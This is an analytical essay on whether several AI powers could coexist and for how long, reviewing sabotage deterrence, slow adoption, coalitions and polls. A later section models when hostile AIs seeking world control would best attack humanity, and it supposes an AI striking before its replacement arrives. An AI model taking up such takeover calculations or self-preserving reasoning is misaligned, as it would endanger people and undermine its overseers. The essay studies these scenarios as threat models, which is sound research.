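Current AI models are close in capability, and the lead changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Jaeho Lee of the research organisation Epoch AI counted 17 changes of top model after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The count runs to about June 2026 and uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's lead at roughly a year and the next longest, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

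Many of these changes left the same company in front. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced OpenAI's GPT-5 at the top in October 2025, with a score of 150.5 against 150.0. The scores are also uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI's table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.3, is better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 161.0. A model's seven weeks at the top therefore don't mean that the lead passes between companies, let alone countries, every seven weeks.

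A second measure compares closed models, whose owners keep the weights private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. It compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lags in time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

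Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the true lag were eight months instead of four, the leader's advantage would rise only from 1.26 to 1.59 with yearly doubling, but from 16 to 256 with monthly doubling.

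The gap between countries looks smaller in some rankings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that American and Chinese models have traded the top place several times since early 2025. It cites the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic was rated 1,503 and the Chinese company Alibaba 1,449. On the usual Elo scale, that 54-point difference means Anthropic's model would win about 58 per cent of direct comparisons.

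Four months is near the low end of the range of leads that Kokotajlo once thought would be decisive, but he was describing a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. The lag formula compares economies that grow along the same path, but a power four months behind on a test could have a much larger economy than the leader and more chips to run its AI. Kokotajlo dropped an example in which Israel has a six-month lead over the United States, because he thought America's far greater computing power would let it catch up quickly.

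The lag of open models measures what anyone can download rather than the strength of any particular power. A small country that downloads an excellent model gets the same software as China, but not China's factories or army. Public rankings also don't show everything the leaders have. For example, Epoch AI's table lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives no score for it. If companies keep their best systems for their own research, the real lead could be much longer than the published one, or a different company could be in front.

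## What could keep several AI powers in balance?

The next large advance could end the close race of 2026, so a lasting balance needs some force that holds back whichever power gets ahead. Writers who think AI powers could coexist have proposed four such forces: sabotage by rivals, slow adoption of new technology, coalitions against the leader, and the advantage defenders have in needing only to block a conquest. None of these writers estimates how many years the balance would last.

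### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain each other by threatening to wreck any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that feared a rival's project would start with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, it would attack the project's computers openly, and as a last resort it would bomb the data centres. If each side expects the other to respond this way, neither has much to gain from seeking dominance.

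*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default, because states that fear a rival's AI already have a motive to sabotage it. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage may delay a rival without stopping it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend the standoff to last for decades. This is a rough upper limit on how long the policy should last, not a forecast of how long it would. The standoff would count as a multipolar AI world if that period begins with human-level AI. If the period begins only when several parties have superintelligence, successful deterrence would prevent it from starting.

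For the regime to be stable, each side must be able to see and damage what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the powers to make clear in advance how they would escalate and which AI projects they would tolerate. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt that these conditions will hold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal suggests. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside are running AI models for customers or training a superintelligence. A state could therefore bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

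*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI might improve surveillance and computer security until covert sabotage no longer worked. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects deterrence by sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They argue that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, so it is sensible to make those threats more stable. This is a good reason to expect sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would keep working.

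A single successful bid for dominance could end the standoff. Suppose there is one serious bid a year, sabotage stops 95 per cent of them, and any bid that succeeds ends the standoff. The standoff then has an even chance of lasting about 13 and a half years. With ten bids a year, that falls to 16 months.

Faster progress would also leave less time to respond. Suppose a project takes a year to get from the first visible signs to the point where nobody can stop it. A government that needs six months to notice, decide and act can still stop it. At ten times the speed, the project takes only 36 days, and the same government would be too late. The government could let machines decide, but a false alarm might then start something like Critch's "flash war" before any human had checked the alarm.

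### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no such emergency. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow even if invention is quick. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around it.

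If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country with the best model doesn't immediately have the best economy or army. Its ministries, hospitals and regiments first have to change how they work, and rivals can obtain similar models in the meantime. This slows the leader more than it restores balance, since the followers' institutions are slow to change too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through society. They don't estimate how long rival powers would coexist, but if no country could dominate until AI was widely adopted, that would imply a minimum of decades.

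The argument from slow adoption is strong if only AI research runs ten times faster, because hospitals would still have to test new treatments and retrain staff. If adoption also ran ten times faster, a change like electrification, which took forty years, would take four. The argument is weakest where one organisation can use AI without waiting for anyone else, as when a laboratory automates its own research in private. If that gave the laboratory a decisive weapon, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not protect its rivals.

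### Coalitions against the leader

An alliance of weaker powers can hold back a strong one. European states of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries repeatedly allied against whichever one threatened to dominate, and players of strategy games do the same. An AI that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several at once. Multiplayer games often settle into two evenly matched alliances that keep fighting without either winning, much like Bostrom's "interminable conflict". If growth eventually levels off, this argument sets no limit on how long the stalemate could last.

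The size of the coalition needed to outweigh the leader depends on how many doublings of output the followers are behind. If output doubles every year, two equal followers outweigh a leader that is four months ahead. If growth becomes ten times faster and the followers are still four months behind, it takes eleven of them. These calculations assume that allies pool everything they have, which human allies rarely do. AI allies could share designs and plans much faster than human allies, but they would still have to act before the leader did.

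A coalition also needs members whose AI is roughly comparable. Training a leading model now takes about three to six months, so a power four months ahead can complete at most one extra round of improvement before a follower reaches the level the leader started from. If training took a tenth as long, the leader could complete about seven to thirteen rounds in the same four months. Whether this would matter depends on how much each round adds. If returns diminish sharply, even thirteen rounds may not improve the leader's AI very much.

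In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that many companies might improve their AIs in lockstep. But their best guess is that there is a qualitative gap, and that the first AI to cross it would leave the rest behind as humans left the other animals. Eleven allied AIs that had not crossed it might be no better off than one.

Division could also return after one power had won. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that minds and states hold together only while they act against outside resistance, and soon fall back into internal conflict without it. A world government would have no outside resistance, so on this view it would decay. This is a reason to doubt that consolidation would be permanent, but not to expect the first period of rivalry to last longer. The argument also generalises from humans, whereas Shulman's superorganisms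 would be made up of copies selected for loyalty and reset before their values could drift. If a machine government's internal politics ran ten times faster than human politics, a century of quarrels would take ten years, and the break-up might come sooner.

### Is it quicker to block than to conquer?

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), comes closest to making duration part of the argument. Wu describes several AIs with different goals, none of which can destroy or control the others, and defines this situation as stable "for a significant amount of time", though not for eternity. Wu argues that such a world could arise, but doesn't estimate how long "a significant amount of time" would be.

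Wu suggests that a breakthrough might not end the balance, because turning a discovery into power takes time and rivals need only find a way to resist, which is usually quicker than finding a way to dominate. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world.

The inequality from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows when this would work. The leader's attack succeeds if it takes less time than the lag and the rival's defence put together. Here are some illustrative cases, in days:

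| Case | Attack | Defence | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 40 | Both survive (100 > 90) |
| Everything ten times faster | 10 | 5 | 4 | Both survive (10 > 9) |
| Preparations ten times faster, same lag | 10 | 5 | 40 | Leader wins (10 < 45) |
| Only defence ten times faster | 100 | 5 | 40 | Both survive (100 > 45) |

In all four cases, a defence takes less time to prepare than an attack, as Wu expects. The leader still wins in the third case because the follower starts too late. So Wu's rule protects the balance only if the follower's lag shrinks along with the preparation times, or if AI helps defenders much more than attackers.

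Wu also expects physical limits to slow the leader. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, used more than 164,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. An AI that needs this much electricity can't expand overnight. But its rivals need electricity too, so the limit slows them as well and doesn't necessarily close the gap. Wu also suggests that competitors might develop in secret. Secrecy would do more to keep the balance, because a leader can't disable a project it doesn't know about.

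### Wanting several powers is not the same as expecting them

Much of the case for having several AI powers is about why it would be better. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technology, states that it aims only to show that multipolar outcomes deserve more attention, not that they are more likely or necessarily better. It warns that a single authority could lock in bad values, stop innovating, and attract ruthless people to the top. It also concedes that a world of many AIs would face a continual risk of one trying to take over.

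The Foresight case includes tools that could help a balance last. One is software such as seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs apart, so an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't get the rest. Another is a personal AI that finds trading partners, negotiates with their AIs and checks that everyone keeps to the deal. The case also lists Drexler's services as a possible route to such a world.

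Strong defences and profitable cooperation could make a takeover harder and less tempting. If attacks came ten times faster, automated programs that find and repair flaws might keep up, but keeping up would be much harder for courts, treaties and voters.

Wu also argues that several AIs would be safer for humans than one. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, others might interfere to stop it gaining an advantage, and people could recover some strength while the AIs fought. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society resilient over keeping AI in a few hands, partly because restrictions would concentrate power. Hendrycks and his co-authors add nonproliferation to deterrence because they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

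These preferences make a balance last only if people with power act on them. Precautions can also prolong a balance that nobody set out to create. Good computer security, for example, stops a hostile AI from seizing its rivals' machines and a friendly AI from disabling hostile ones.

### Why rivals might strike first

A balance can fail because everyone involved expects it to fail. The Foresight case warns that rival powers might launch a catastrophic attack to stop a single project that looked likely to take over the world. Sabotage is meant to deter such projects, but a state that expects to be sabotaged has a reason to attack the saboteur first.

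The danger is greatest among AIs that each want control of everything. They cannot all succeed, so each is a threat to the rest, and every newly built AI makes victory less likely for those that already exist. An AI that waits grows stronger but meets more competitors. A simple model divides its chance of defeating humanity by the number of AIs in the contest, on the assumption that each is equally likely to win the fight that follows:

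chance of final victory = chance of defeating humanity ÷ number of AIs

Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. The chance of defeating humanity reaches 100 per cent after 6.6 years. By then there are about 15 AIs, so each one's chance of final victory is nearly 7 per cent. That is the best moment to attack, because the chance of final victory falls afterwards. If the two growth rates are swapped, each year of waiting cuts the chance of final victory by a quarter, so the best moment to attack is immediately, with a 1 per cent chance. Weak AIs therefore have more reason to attack early than strong ones.

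If both rates are ten times faster, the 6.6 years become eight months. If only the number of AIs grows ten times faster, waiting is never worthwhile. Software updates could quickly increase that number, because a new version with slightly different goals competes with the old one, and the old version may have to act before its replacement arrives.

Alliances don't easily solve the problem. In a simple example, two AIs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both wait. If only one strikes, its chance rises to 51 per cent and the other's falls to 10 per cent. If both strike, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up worse off than if both had waited.

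A modest punishment for striking would give two rival AIs reason to wait only if each were confident that the other would wait too. If the penalty were two percentage points, each would have to be at least 89 per cent sure. A stronger third power could impose a heavier punishment, if the two could trust it not to attack them both.

The model makes war look more likely by assuming that each AI wants everything and can't share. Wu points out that world domination might not be the best way for an AI with several goals to serve them. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational rivals should usually prefer a bargain, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They fight when they misjudge each other's strength, or can't trust a promise to hold once the balance of power shifts. AIs that could inspect each other's code might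 overcome both problems and divide the world between them. If they couldn't, rapid growth would make the second problem worse, because a division that was fair at first might look like a mistake two months later.

The other AIs might also ally against whichever one was closest to winning, then against the next one to take the lead. That would keep the world multipolar, though hardly peaceful, and humans might survive because the AIs were preoccupied with one another.

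### What people have been asked

The available polls ask whether one power will dominate, or whether several would be bad, but not how long several would last.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 64 per cent chance to the statement *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. "Sufficiently long" means long enough for the first superintelligence to become "more powerful than any single government". The sociologist Jacy Anthis, whose list of predictions supplied the question, explained in the comments that this must happen before anyone creates a second superintelligence.

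So the market is about which of two events comes first. It could resolve yes in a world that was still multipolar, if a superintelligence were stronger than the American government but weaker than all governments together. If a second superintelligence came first and the two merged a week later, it would resolve no, even though the multipolar period had lasted only a week. The 64 per cent is weak evidence even about the order of these events, because the page lists only about 18 traders and the market closes in 2300, so they have little prospect of being proved right or wrong.

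In June 2026, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) polled EA Forum readers on the seven statements in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. One was "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". The answers don't show how long readers expect a multipolar world to last. A reader could agree and expect a singleton within days, or disagree and expect rivalry for a thousand years. Someone who expected fierce competition at first and cooperation later would have to average the two periods into one answer.

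Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), who ran the poll, said in the comments that full agreement should mean certainty. One respondent chose the maximum because she thought extreme suffering was much more likely in a multipolar world and would be far worse than a 90 per cent loss. Another doubted the statement because reasonable powers could have smart AIs negotiate for them. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports more than 60 comments across the seven polls, but that figure does not show how many people voted.

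The second round was larger, with 1,444 votes on 15 statements (about 96 each) and a separate panel of 14 researchers. CaML's *What Is the Alignment Community Thinking* reports the results, which cover topics such as animal suffering, AI consciousness and deceptive AI, but not the number of AI powers.

The 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, put more careful questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a single hostile superintelligence, both of Christiano's 2019 stories, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed widely about which was most likely. Those who favoured the single superintelligence did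 not have to say whether it would take over in the first week of advanced AI or after fifty years of rivalry.
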